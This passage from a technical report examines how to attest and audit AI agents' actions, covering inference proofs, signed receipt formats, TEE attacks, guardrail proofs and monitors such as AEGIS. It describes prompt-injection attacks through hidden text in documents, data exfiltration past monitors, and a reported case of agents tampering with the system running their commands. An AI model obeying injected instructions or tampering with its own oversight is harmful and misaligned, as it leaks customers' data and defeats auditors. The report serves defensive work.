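or less than one in a thousand. Among 192 such replies, one would expect about 0.2 complete matches. The calculation is crude, since disagreements probably cluster and a model's own replies are more predictable than Wikipedia. Random sampling would make a full match even less likely.

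A failed match therefore cannot distinguish a dishonest provider from an honest one that uses floating-point arithmetic. To detect substitution, researchers would have to score replies from other models too and find a threshold that separates those scores from the right model's. FlashProve's looser setting needs such a threshold. If it is too strict, honest replies fail, and if it is too loose, a similar but cheaper model may pass. Ticong adds that a pass under this setting does not prove how the text was generated.

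### Two ways round the mismatch

One solution is to serve customers the integer model. Solberg's Sable does this, and its proof covers every token of the reply, where the reply stops, and any random choices. On one GPU, proving a 4,096-token sequence for Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. That proof was about 135 MiB and took 19 seconds to check. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation.

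However, Sable doesn't hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so the system suits open models, whose weights are already public. The provider also has to accept that whole-number arithmetic changes the model's answers.

Song takes the opposite approach and leaves the floating-point service as it is. (Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is an independent researcher's project, not an Anthropic product.) The server records intermediate results as it works and commits to them. A later proof checks a random sample of the calculations and allows each the rounding error that honest hardware would produce. If a share σ of the computation is bad and the proof samples k pieces, the chance of catching it is

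1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Song's standard setting draws 105 samples from each of three groups and is designed to catch a provider that falsifies at least half of the work. A single attempt to cheat would go undetected by one group's samples with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability needs to be this low because a provider could make many proofs in private and publish one that happens to pass. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹.

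But the design would let a provider pass even if it replaced slightly less than half of the tokens in every reply. Song argues that real cheating usually affects the whole reply, as when a provider sends the request to a cheaper model. That is plausible when the motive is to cut costs, but it is less reassuring when investigating a harmful action, because a few altered tokens could change the address to which an agent sends a file.

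The method is also still slow. A complete proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds to produce the reply. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1% of replies, chosen at random. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also proposes sampling part of the computation, which reduces the work but gives less certainty.

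### What customers can test for themselves

A customer can compare replies in bulk without the provider's help. The insurer might send fifty prompts twenty times each to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then measure how much the two sets of replies differ. It would then shuffle all the replies into two random sets and measure again, repeating this thousands of times. If the shuffled sets almost never differ as much as the original ones, the service and the reference copy probably behave differently.

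This test fails when substitution is rare. If only a fifth of the replies come from another model, the difference between the two sets of replies is about a fifth of what it would be under full substitution, and the customer needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect it. Song cites an earlier study in which such tests failed at substitution rates of 20% or less. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model.

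For a closed model, the insurer has no reference copy. It could save replies to a fixed set of prompts each week and compare them with later ones. This would show whether the service's behaviour had changed around the date of the upload, but not which layer had changed or which model produced the upload request.

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can do much better. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which compares the tokens in a reply with the trusted copy's predictions and allows for harmless numerical noise. Song reports that their methods separated 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly. Another method, TOPLOC, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. This is about 8 KB for 1,024 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 19 MB.

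Both methods require the checker to have the model's weights and the full text, and some versions also require the random seed. The insurer has no access to a closed model's weights, but it could ask the AI company to give access to an independent evaluator, who could run these tests on stored replies. The insurer would then have to trust the evaluator, but would avoid most of the computation that a cryptographic proof requires.

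### Can a customer buy such a proof?

As of early November 2026, no commercial provider appears to attach cryptographic proofs of this kind to its replies. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, found no current plans to introduce FlashProve at Anthropic or other laboratories. The public code is an unmaintained research project, and Ticong notes that Anthropic has not announced integrating it with its commercial Claude services.

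A company called Attestable may be closer to a product. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports Attestable's early results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. On one H100, the system proved 53 to 77 tokens per second and handled sequences of about 16,000 tokens. Each proof was under 8 MiB and took less than a second to check. If the figures are right, these proofs would be much more practical to check than FlashProve's. Outsiders cannot confirm the figures, because Attestable has not published its code or named its proof system.

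The FAR.AI report *AViD Workshop 2026* is more optimistic about proving which model version is running. It describes this as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because an auditor could tell whether a service still runs the model that outsiders evaluated. The measurements so far support its feasibility for short texts and for open models. For an agent that reads long claim files with a closed model, measured weights in a TEE are more practical, if the AI company offers them.

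## How are separate attestations tied to one action?

Suppose the insurer's auditor has collected three valid documents. A hardware report shows that one of the hosting company's servers loaded version 7 of the sandbox profile. The software firm's signature covers version 2.3 of the repair skill. The AI company's proof shows that a particular model version produced a particular reply. All three could be unrelated to the upload. The hosting company may have forty servers, and the agent may have run on one that still had version 6. The software firm signed its skill once for every customer, so the signature doesn't show that this agent used it, and the reply may belong to another insurance claim.

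To connect the documents, the auditor needs a receipt, which is a signed record that ties one action to the parts that produced it. Nobody should be able to swap one of the receipt's documents for another, and the receipt should show that the documents describe the afternoon of the upload.

### Binding by hash

The basic method is to include the hash of one document in another before signing the second. If the server signs a record containing the hashes of the uploaded file and a hardware report, nobody can later pair that file with a different report without invalidating the signature.

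This works only if the signing key belongs to the machine that the report describes. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), which proposes a receipt format for single model calls, describes an attack that is possible when the key and the report are not linked. The attacker takes over the software in the TEE and copies its signing key, then gets a genuine hardware report about another workload and signs receipts that contain that report's hash. The signature is valid and the hash is correct, but the report describes the wrong software.

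The defence is to bind in both directions, so that the receipt identifies the report by its hash and the report identifies the key, as in the TEE method for model versions. An IETF (2026) draft on AI attestation receipts warns that although a checker can use a public key inside a receipt to confirm that nobody has altered the receipt, the checker has to find out elsewhere whose key it is.

Chips leave little room for such additions. Intel TDX allows 64 bytes, so software with more to include has to hash it first, and it must lay out the fields so that different values never produce the same text to hash. If it simply joined a profile number and a receipt number, profile 7 with receipt 12 and profile 71 with receipt 2 would both give "712", and so the same hash. Tsyrulnikov's recipe for Intel's chips avoids this by prefixing most fields with their length.

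### Showing when somebody signed

RFC 9334, the attestation standard from the first section, offers three ways to show that evidence is recent.

| Method | What the server includes in what it signs | What this shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time on its own clock | When the server claims to have signed | The clock may be wrong, or the hosting company may have set it |
| Nonce | An unpredictable number from the repair firm | The server signed after the repair firm sent the number | An outsider has to trust the repair firm about when that was |
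| Epoch identifier | A value that a shared service sends to everybody at intervals | The server signed after that interval began | The result is only as precise as the interval, and everybody depends on the service |

A timestamp offers little protection against the hosting company. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, the protected software takes the time from the host machine.

A nonce is much better, but Tsyrulnikov points out that it proves freshness only to the party that issued it. An auditor who arrives a month later did not see the repair firm send the number. The nonce also sets only the earliest possible time of signing. To set the latest, somebody outside the hosting company has to record when the signed receipt arrived:

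nonce sent < receipt signed < receipt logged

If the repair firm sent its nonce at 14:02:10 and an independent log accepted the receipt at 14:02:14, the server signed the receipt within those four seconds, so the hosting company could not have written it that evening, after the customer complained.

### The interval between check and use

A recent signature can cover an old measurement, and the sandbox profile may have changed since that measurement. Tsyrulnikov notes that software in a TEE typically obtains its hardware report at startup and refers to that report in every receipt. Such a receipt shows that a key belonging to the measured software signed the record, but not that the action took place when the hardware made the report.

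The hosting company could close this interval by making the profile impossible to change after measurement, or shorten it by measuring the profile again just before each upload. KNOX's hardware signatures took only milliseconds, so a server could repeat the measurement for every upload, though perhaps not every time the agent reads a file.

Another option is to require the server to record each profile change by extending a TPM register before it applies the new profile. The auditor can then compare a quote from before the upload with one from after it. If the register values are equal, the server recorded no change in between. However, an administrator could restart the machine with a different profile and then restart it again with the approved one, which would restore the old value. The auditor should therefore also compare the restart counts in the two quotes.

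### A receipt for the upload

No existing format appears to have fields for everything the auditor wants, so the receipt below is invented. In this example, the harness runs in a TEE on the hosting company's server. The repair firm's portal sends a nonce, the server signs the receipt and sends it with the file, and the portal returns a signed acknowledgement.

The key created inside the TEE signs the whole receipt, so changing any field afterwards would break the signature. The last column instead shows what the auditor would notice if the server had signed a different value in the first place.

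| Field | Who signs the fact behind it | What a different value would break |
|---|---|---|
| **Action:** upload to portal.repairfirm.example/photos | The server; the repair firm confirms it in the acknowledgement | The match with the portal's log |
| **File:** hash of what the agent sent | The server; the repair firm confirms it | The match with the file in the portal |
| **Sandbox profile:** hash of version 7 | The insurer and the hosting company sign the approved text; the chip signs the measurement | The match with the approved profile or with the hardware report |
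| **Skills:** hash of the list of installed skills | The software firm signs its skill; the insurer signs the approved list | The match with the approved list |
| **Model reply:** hash of the AI company's record of the reply that asked for the upload | The AI company | The link from the upload to a model version |
| **Authority:** hash of the system prompt and the access grant | The insurer | The evidence that the insurer allowed this kind of upload |
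| **Nonce:** the portal's number | The repair firm, if it signs its request | The proof that the receipt is no older than the request |
| **Hardware report:** hash of the report that contains the receipt key | The chip, with the manufacturer's endorsement | The link from the receipt to a measured server |
| **Previous receipt:** hash of the one before | The server | The order of the agent's actions |
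| **Acknowledgement** (added by the portal): hash of this receipt and of the file received | The repair firm | The agreement between sender and recipient |

Suppose the hosting company had loaded version 6 of the profile by mistake. An accurate receipt would contain the hash of version 6, and the auditor would see that it differs from the approved hash. If the receipt falsely contained the hash of version 7, it would not match the measurement in the hardware report.

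For the second check, Tsyrulnikov requires the checker to compare every measurement in a receipt with the hardware report, byte for byte. But the software that writes the receipt can omit optional measurements, which on Intel's chips include the registers that identify the application. A receipt without them could still match the report in everything it contains, so the checker also needs a list of required measurements.

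The AI company can sign hashes of the request and the model's reply, but the harness, on another company's server, turned that reply into an upload. The auditor has to read the reply to see whether it specified the whole claim file or the harness sent more than it specified. If the receipt contains only hashes, the auditor can do this only if somebody kept the text.

A hash also may not keep the hashed text secret. If the text could only be "approve" or "reject", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents such guessing, but then the auditor needs both the number and the text to check the hash.

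The signature on an AIR receipt covers the whole receipt, which can make its 18 fields look equally reliable when they are not. Tsyrulnikov classifies each field by who could confirm it. A checker can rely on two of them after validating the hardware report and comparing the fields with it. Outsiders can confirm four more if they have the right material, such as the original request or a reference hash for the model. For the other 12, including the model's name, the version label and the time, a checker has to trust the software that signed them.

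### An experiment with an emulated TPM

Sokolov used a program that imitates a TPM on one workstation to test the central step, which ties an action's outcome to a hardware report. A simulated start-up extended registers 0 to 3, and register 3 received an invented digest that stood in for the model file. Sokolov then made up a record of an authorised agent action, hashed its outcome, and put the hash and a fresh nonce into the part of the quote that TPMs reserve for outside data. A small program checked the signature, the outside data and the register values.

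| What changed | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested | The signature and nonce were valid, and the registers matched the saved good state |
| Register 3 received a different digest, as if somebody had swapped the model | Contested | The signature was valid, but the registers did not match |
| The first quote came back as the answer to a new nonce | Expired | The quote contained the old nonce |
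| A forged outcome came with the first quote | Rejected before any verdict | The quote contained the hash of the real outcome |

Attested, contested and expired describe the platform. Sokolov pairs them with three terms for the agent's permission: authorised, unauthorised and indeterminate. A checker determines the permission from the action record and the policy alone. The pairs give nine possible verdicts, but the experiment produced only three because its invented action was always authorised. Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting pair, because the agent's log looks clean but the hardware report shows that the platform was not what the operator claimed.

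A two-word verdict is more useful to an auditor than a single pass or fail. But the vocabulary has no good term for a platform that supplied no evidence or a check that reached no conclusion, and those may be the most common results after an incident. "Expired" also covers both a replayed quote, which may be attempted fraud, and a certificate that somebody forgot to renew.

As Sokolov acknowledges, the experiment only demonstrates that the pieces fit together. It used no real TPM, measured no model file and did not check a manufacturer's endorsement, and its action record did not come from a real agent. Only the replayed nonce tested the "expired" verdict. All four results are also what one would expect from the rules for signatures and registers.

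The rejected forgery shows only that nobody can replace the outcome after the TPM has signed the quote. The TPM signs whatever hash it receives in that field, so an intruder on the server who could request a quote could get a signed hash of an invented upload. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that only the approved software could use the key that signs the quotes.

The binding also doesn't make the outcome reproducible. Sokolov suggests measuring the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator as well, but that would help only if the later run used exactly the same numerical software.

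### Formats for the evidence

Companies can exchange such receipts only if they agree on a format. Most candidates are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for discussion. An individual draft is its authors' proposal, not a standard. Drafts expire after six months unless somebody renews or replaces them. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an earlier proposal for agents, has already expired.

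Several of them build on the same general standard. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, 2025) defines a signed container for claims about a device or its software. It has no fields for AI, so other documents, called profiles, have to add them.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes fields for the hash of a model, the hash of an input policy and the addresses an agent may call. Its most useful idea for a dispute between suppliers is nesting, in which one token contains others, each signed by a different owner. For example, the hosting company could sign a token for its server that contains the insurer's token for the agent, which in turn contains the AI company's token for the model. A lead verifier would send each token to a specialist verifier with the keys to check its owner's signature. If any token failed, the whole set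 would fail unless the policy allowed exceptions.

The profile describes an agent, though, and has no field for a particular upload. In Messous's examples, only the outermost token contains a nonce, so a model token inside it could be months old. For a model the agent reaches over the internet, the draft falls back on an identifier the provider vouches for. The draft's security considerations section is still blank.

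Each receipt in Tsyrulnikov's AIR format covers only one event, a single model call. It contains hashes of the model, the request, the reply and the hardware report. It has no hash of the sandbox profile, only a text label for the policy version, and checkers must reject receipts with extra fields. An agent that calls its model thirty times would produce thirty receipts, linked only by sequence numbers that the software itself assigns. The receipts also don't cover the graphics processor, where most of a large model's computation runs.

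AIR has working code, but the claims for it have become more modest. In the March version, Tsyrulnikov reported successful end-to-end tests on three platforms, including one with an NVIDIA H100. The July version calls the code a demonstration and says that only the AWS Nitro version fully ties a receipt to a measured TEE. On Intel TDX, the receipt refers to a report from start-up while a separate report attests the signing key, which is the kind of gap the format forbids. Tsyrulnikov also filed a patent disclosure for the draft in March, so companies may want to ask about licences before they adopt it.

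*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) takes a whole session as the unit. Its record holds messages, tool calls, results, reasoning and system events in a common format, and software could translate different suppliers' logs into that format. The draft's first goal is to assure a reader that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone cannot do that. When OpenAI's agents tampered with the system that ran their commands, a signature on the resulting transcript would still have been valid. The draft therefore also relies on attestation of how the recording was made.

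None of these formats gives an auditor independent proof of when a record existed. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is meant to provide it. A company submits a signed statement to a log that only allows additions, and the log's operator returns a receipt, signed by the operator, which proves that the log accepted the statement. Everyone is also supposed to see the same history in the log, so the hosting company couldn't show one version to the insurer and another to the repair firm.

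*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts this to agents. The operator signs a record of each consequential action, such as a payment or a transfer of regulated data, and sends it to an independent custodian. The record contains hashes of the input, the outcome and each tool call. Each record also continues a hash chain like KNOX's, and every link includes the time of the action and the agent's identifier.

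The custodian rejects a record that does not continue the chain or that the operator submits more than 300 seconds after capturing it. For each record it accepts, it signs and returns a receipt with the time of admission. This would give the insurer's auditor an upper limit on the record's time, which a nonce does not provide. However, the record describes the model and harness in a line of text, with no hash of either. Emirdag also concedes that an operator and a custodian who collude could invent or suppress records. An honest custodian still can't log an action that nobody reports to it.

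TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is the most ambitious of these efforts. It combines EAT, SCITT and several other standards into one record of the software that ran, the policies in force, the kinds of data involved and the tools the agent used. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing for AI, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026.

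That list is close to what the insurer needs, but the claims about it come from the companies behind it. OPAQUE's chief executive says TRACE can "prove what [agents] actually did". A hardware-backed record can prove which software wrote it, but its list of tool calls is only as accurate as that software. OPAQUE also reports more than 135,000 downloads of its code library in ten weeks. This is weak evidence of use, because automated systems can download the same library many times.

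It is unclear who will do the technical work on TRACE. OPAQUE's announcement named an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, as host. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later corrected its report because OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed the group from their statements.

| Format | What one record describes | Standing in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EAT | Any device or software | IETF standards-track document (RFC 9711, April 2025) |
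| EAT profile for agents | An agent and its models | Individual draft; this version expired on 27 August 2026 |
| AIR | One model call | Individual draft; expires on 6 January 2027 |
| Agent conversation records | One session | Individual draft; this version expired on 29 August 2026 |
| SCITT architecture | Any signed statement in a log | Published by the IETF as RFC 9943 |
| SCITT profile for agents | One consequential action | Individual draft; this version expired on 15 October 2026 |
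| TRACE | One agent or other protected workload | Open specification at the Linux Foundation; not an IETF standard |

AIR and the two agent profiles have no dedicated field for a hash of the installed skills or of the complete sandbox profile. A hardware measurement could cover the skills and the sandbox profile if the hosting company builds them into the image the server measures. Otherwise the insurer and its suppliers would have to add the fields themselves, which EAT allows but AIR does not.

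## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

Suppose the insurer and its suppliers have solved these problems of format and timing, so that the receipt for the upload is complete, its signatures are valid, and every hash matches its reference value. The agent may still have sent a customer's medical report to a repair firm, because none of the signed statements describes how the model would react to the documents it read.

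### The same parts, a different document

An agent's action depends on four things:

action = F(w, c, x, r)

Here w is the model's weights, and c is the other parts that somebody can approve in advance: the harness, skills, sandbox profile and system prompt. x is everything the agent reads during the task. r is the random choices and rounding differences that affect which tokens the model produces. Attestation can fix w and c, but x changes with every claim and r changes with every run.

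A hash of w identifies the weights without describing what they do. No known method can determine from a large model's weights how it will treat every possible document. Running the model on one document shows only what it did with that document on that run. Even a FlashProve proof would confirm only that the approved model produced the harmful reply.

Suppose a dishonest employee of the repair firm writes the damage estimate and gives it to the customer, who sends it to the insurer. The employee has added white text on a white background, stating that the workshop also needs every other document in the folder and that the agent should upload them with the photographs. The sandbox allows uploads to the page for photographs without checking their contents. The table compares two versions of the claim that differ only in the estimate.

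| What the auditor checks | Ordinary estimate | Estimate with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox profile | Matches version 7 | Matches version 7 |
| Repair skill | Matches version 2.3 | Matches version 2.3 |
| Model version and system prompt | Match the approved ones | Match the approved ones |
| Hash of what the agent read | No reference value | No reference value |
| What the agent uploads | Photographs and estimate | The whole claim file |

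The documents have no reference value because nobody can approve a document before it arrives. The receipt can contain a hash of the estimate, which helps an auditor who later finds the hidden text, but there is nothing to compare the hash with when the estimate arrives. The model might also follow the hidden text in only one run out of twenty, even though all twenty runs have the same attested parts.

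*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a security framework for agents, describes a similar attack on a company that pays its bills with an AI assistant. Hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's.

Stricter checks on the agent's identity would not stop either attack. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a correctly authenticated agent can exceed its mandate as soon as the check ends, through an injected instruction, an invented tool call or a change between model versions. Measuring the weights would reveal only the version change. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the system checks the model, tools and prompt once, when a request enters, so other controls have to contain any injected instruction that the agent reads later.

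### Proving that a safety check ran

Many operators add a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks those that break a rule. Customers usually have to trust the operator's claim that it is switched on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by Jin, Duan and colleagues, describes a way to prove that the guardrail is on while keeping the rest of the agent secret.

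The operator places a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. A TEE measures the wrapper as it loads. The wrapper then loads the operator's private agent, which the measurement does not cover. When the agent answers input x with response r, the hardware signs the measurement together with

d = H(x, r)

The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the question and answer, and compares both results with the signed document. If they match, the answer to that question came from an agent running behind the guardrail.

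Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw on AWS Nitro Enclaves, with GPT-5.1 as the model. Inside the TEE, a local relay was the agent's only route to a model and applied the guardrail to everything that passed through it. The team tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. They then changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. The user's checks detected every change, as expected with hashes and signatures.

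| Step | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and a user could check the result in 5 milliseconds. The times varied so much between requests that the percentages are only approximate. Because the TEE has to hold the whole system in memory, the server cost 18.5 times as much, but an insurer could easily afford the $0.19 an hour, up from about one cent.

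The proof is little evidence of how well the guardrail works. In the team's tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements. Neither tool is designed to detect that a medical report is being sent to a repair firm.

An operator with a valid proof can still deceive the customer. Since the guardrail is public and the agent is private, the operator can test wordings on a copy of the guardrail until a misleading answer gets through. The researchers' example is a financial news agent that gives false advice with a valid proof attached. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the private agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting operators add only text there, not programs.

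The version the team demonstrated on Telegram, a messaging service, has a further weakness because its signed data leave out the user's question. An operator could take an attested "Yes, that is safe" from a harmless conversation and present it as the answer to a different question.

GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, so the hardware report covered the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself, the model that judged the text. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust those services, and warn that nobody should yet treat the proof as "proof of safety". They would like the research community to agree on which guardrails are good enough to require. That would prevent an operator from choosing a useless guardrail, but a determined operator could still search for wordings that defeat a good one.

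### Attesting a ceiling

Another approach is to attest a ceiling, a limit that holds whatever the model outputs. If P is the set of permitted actions, the claim is that F(w, c, x, r) stays within P for every x and r. An auditor can test this claim without predicting the model's output, because other software enforces the limit. If the insurer copies only the photographs and the estimate into the agent's folder, and the sandbox works, the agent cannot follow the hidden text's instruction to send the medical report, because it has no access to the report.

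This is the best protection against the attack on the insurer, but it works only for harm that the insurer can rule out in advance. The agent could still upload photographs of the wrong car or accept an inflated estimate. The ceiling also has to rise with the agent's duties. If the agent needs medical reports to settle injury claims, the insurer has to allow access to them and find another way to control where they go.

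KNOX, the research prototype by Duddu and colleagues, limits the agent to a plan for each task, which hidden text cannot change. But the planner needs the details of each call in advance, and the simulated services in the tests returned only placeholder responses. An agent that has to open a document to determine which file to send would be harder to control this way.

KNOX distinguishes between rules that a program can check exactly and rules that require judgement. For example, a hospital's agent may have legal grounds to send a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment, but not to a marketing company. KNOX leaves such questions to its privacy judge, a language model that assesses each disclosure by its sender, recipient, patient, type of information and purpose. For these rules, the ceiling therefore depends on how a model behaves, and the judge missed some unlawful disclosures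 in the tests.

Despite their name, the "behavior certificates" proposed by Neelou and colleagues only list the tools, files and commands that an agent may use. The agent's developer or the company using it can sign them. In the invoice case, a certificate would limit the assistant to reading, so it could not schedule the payment, but it would not show that the assistant had ever read an invoice correctly. Neelou and colleagues report no measured results, and they warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

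### Testing the agent and signing the result

A tester can also observe how the agent behaves and sign a report. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that compares an agent's behavior with its agent card, a public list of what the agent can do. The tool uses the card to write three kinds of test question. If the agent looks up current weather, the tool might ask it to give the weather in Paris, schedule a meeting, or say how much snow fell in Boston last winter. The agent should refuse the snow question, which sounds like its job but concerns past weather.

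A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. It halves that reply's score if the agent used a declared tool on a question it should have refused. If the agent used an undeclared tool in any test, its whole trust score falls to zero. Checking the records can expose misconduct that the reply doesn't show, such as when an agent calls a tool that its card doesn't mention and then politely refuses the request.

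Red Hat reports that agents most often overstepped on questions that resembled their real work, but gives no figures. The tool tests only single exchanges, after the agent has been built, and the scoring model may share the agent's weaknesses. The tool also sends every test as a message from the user, so it doesn't test for instructions hidden in documents. The insurer's agent could get a perfect score and still follow a hidden instruction to send the claim file.

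As described, AgentTrust does not sign its test results. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes another project in which Red Hat signs agent cards, but that signature shows how the card was built, not how the agent behaved. The test results could also be signed, or the tests could be run inside a TEE to prove that they took place. Jin and colleagues cite an existing design, attestable audits, which proves that the model a user is talking to has passed a set of security tests.

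*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not show that a report includes every relevant fact. A tester could run the test questions five times and sign only the best result. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an observation of behaviour as "candidate evidence" that somebody still has to evaluate. When an AI system makes the assessment, the evaluator needs to know the assessment's source, scope, age and certainty, and perhaps whether the assessing system is reliable.

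"Behavioural attestation" should therefore mean signed evidence of what an agent did over a stated period and under stated conditions, which does not prove what the agent will do next. Test results can support a limited forecast. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such tests is below about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 claims. This bound applies to real claims only if they resemble the tests, and an attacker will look for a document unlike those tested.

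### Watching the agent every second

Continuous monitoring avoids some of these problems because it covers the real task. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and an agent normally has all the access of the person who started it. An attacker can plant instructions in a shared data file and take over an agent that has valid credentials. The agent can then leak data in the encrypted messages it sends to its model provider, because the computing centre has to allow those messages.

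The AEGIS system gives each job a signed profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes it may use. A monitoring program in the kernel records the agent's system calls. Every second, the server signs a bundle of evidence, including a log of the files the agent opened and the amount of data it moved, and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and can slow the job, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend it or end it. It also compares agents with one another, since one may leave data in a shared folder for another to send out, much as two skills that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

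On a real server, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in three trials each, after about half a second. The delay was that long because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. By then the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes. In a controlled version of the same attacks, the complete stolen messages were 50 to 521 bytes long, so AEGIS probably raised the alarm after nearly all the data had gone. Even 50 bytes is enough for an international bank account number, which has at most 34 characters.

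The alternatives that Li and colleagues tested, such as a strict sandbox and a filter for outgoing data, each caught at most two of the four attacks in the controlled version. AEGIS caught all four, but catching one of them required a list of known attack phrases that is off by default. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. Monitoring added very little load to the verifier, although opening and reading files took 24% to 28% longer in a worst-case test.

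AEGIS detects violations but does not prevent the first one, and the researchers acknowledge that its detection depends on how well the profile is written. The insurer's upload would probably have passed. The agent had permission to read the claim folder and to send files to the page for photographs, so the signed evidence would have recorded only permitted reads followed by a permitted upload. A stricter profile could have forbidden the agent to open the medical report, but then the sandbox could have blocked the agent from opening it. The signed record would still help an auditor, provided that nobody had tampered with the kernel or the monitoring program, since AEGIS relies on both.

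### Requiring facts before an action

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes controlling the action rather than the agent's behaviour, much as institutions treat doctors. A pharmacy needs evidence that a doctor has a valid licence before it supplies a controlled drug, but it doesn't examine the doctor's reasoning.

Under this scheme, the agent cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. It tells a central service, the hub, what it wants to do, and the hub returns a random identifier and a list of facts to confirm. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact from an independent source. Every statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so.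 Otherwise, the hub refuses it.

In one example, an agent tries to release new software to customers. The testing system must confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, the review system must confirm that two people approved the code, and a security scanner must confirm that it found no serious flaws.

The scheme would work well against the false invoice. The hub could require the company's supplier register to confirm the bank account number before any payment. The attacker's number would not be in the register, so the payment would fail even if the hidden text had completely misled the assistant. A sandbox could not make this check, because whether an account belongs to a supplier does not depend on the state of the computer.

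For the insurer, a claims database could confirm that this repair firm was handling this car, but another source would have to confirm that the file contained only photographs or an estimate. This would be simple if a person had labelled each document on arrival. If another AI model had to classify the file, the insurer would again depend on a model's judgement, and hidden text might mislead that model too. The statement would also have to include the file's hash. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a photograph and then send the medical report.

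Salfeld-Nebgen has published working code for the scheme but no measurements of its speed or its resistance to attack. A signed statement can be false if its source is wrong or compromised, and a fact may change between the check and the action. Shorter expiry times reduce the risk of such a change but make the agent collect evidence more often, which would be too slow for routine work. Someone also has to decide which actions are risky enough to require evidence. The insurer might well have required it for payments but treated an upload to a regular repair firm as routine.

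The hub also has no information about the agent's purpose. An agent could divide a harmful task into steps that each meet the rules, just as a doctor can write a correct prescription for an improper purpose. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests having a person review unusual requests, but a request to send documents to the repair firm already mending the car would not have looked unusual.

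## How can one organisation check another's agent?

The auditor can ask the insurer's suppliers for evidence because each has a contract with the insurer. The repair firm is in a weaker position because it has to decide within seconds whether to deal with an agent it did not choose, running on a server it cannot inspect. If the repair firm has also replaced its portal with its own agent, which answers questions about repairs and accepts documents, the insurer has the same problem with that agent.

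### What changes at the boundary

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation runs every agent, so it can read any log, change any setting and switch off any agent.

Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules, by joint agreement or through a marketplace's terms, but each controls only its own agents. The insurer and the repair firm could work this way.

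In **open environments**, there is no common authority, and an agent may have to deal with strangers. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any stranger may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

When the insurer's agent deals with the repair firm's agent, nobody has authority over both, so neither company can overrule the other if their logs disagree about which files arrived. Signing the logs would not show which one was correct. The companies may even use the same word differently. A field labelled "authorised" could mean that the insurer has approved the repair, or only that the customer has asked for it.

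Neither company can look at the other's servers, and both have reasons to keep their configurations secret. For example, the insurer's system prompt may contain the highest price the agent should accept for a repair, and a list of the agent's tools would help an attacker decide where to start.

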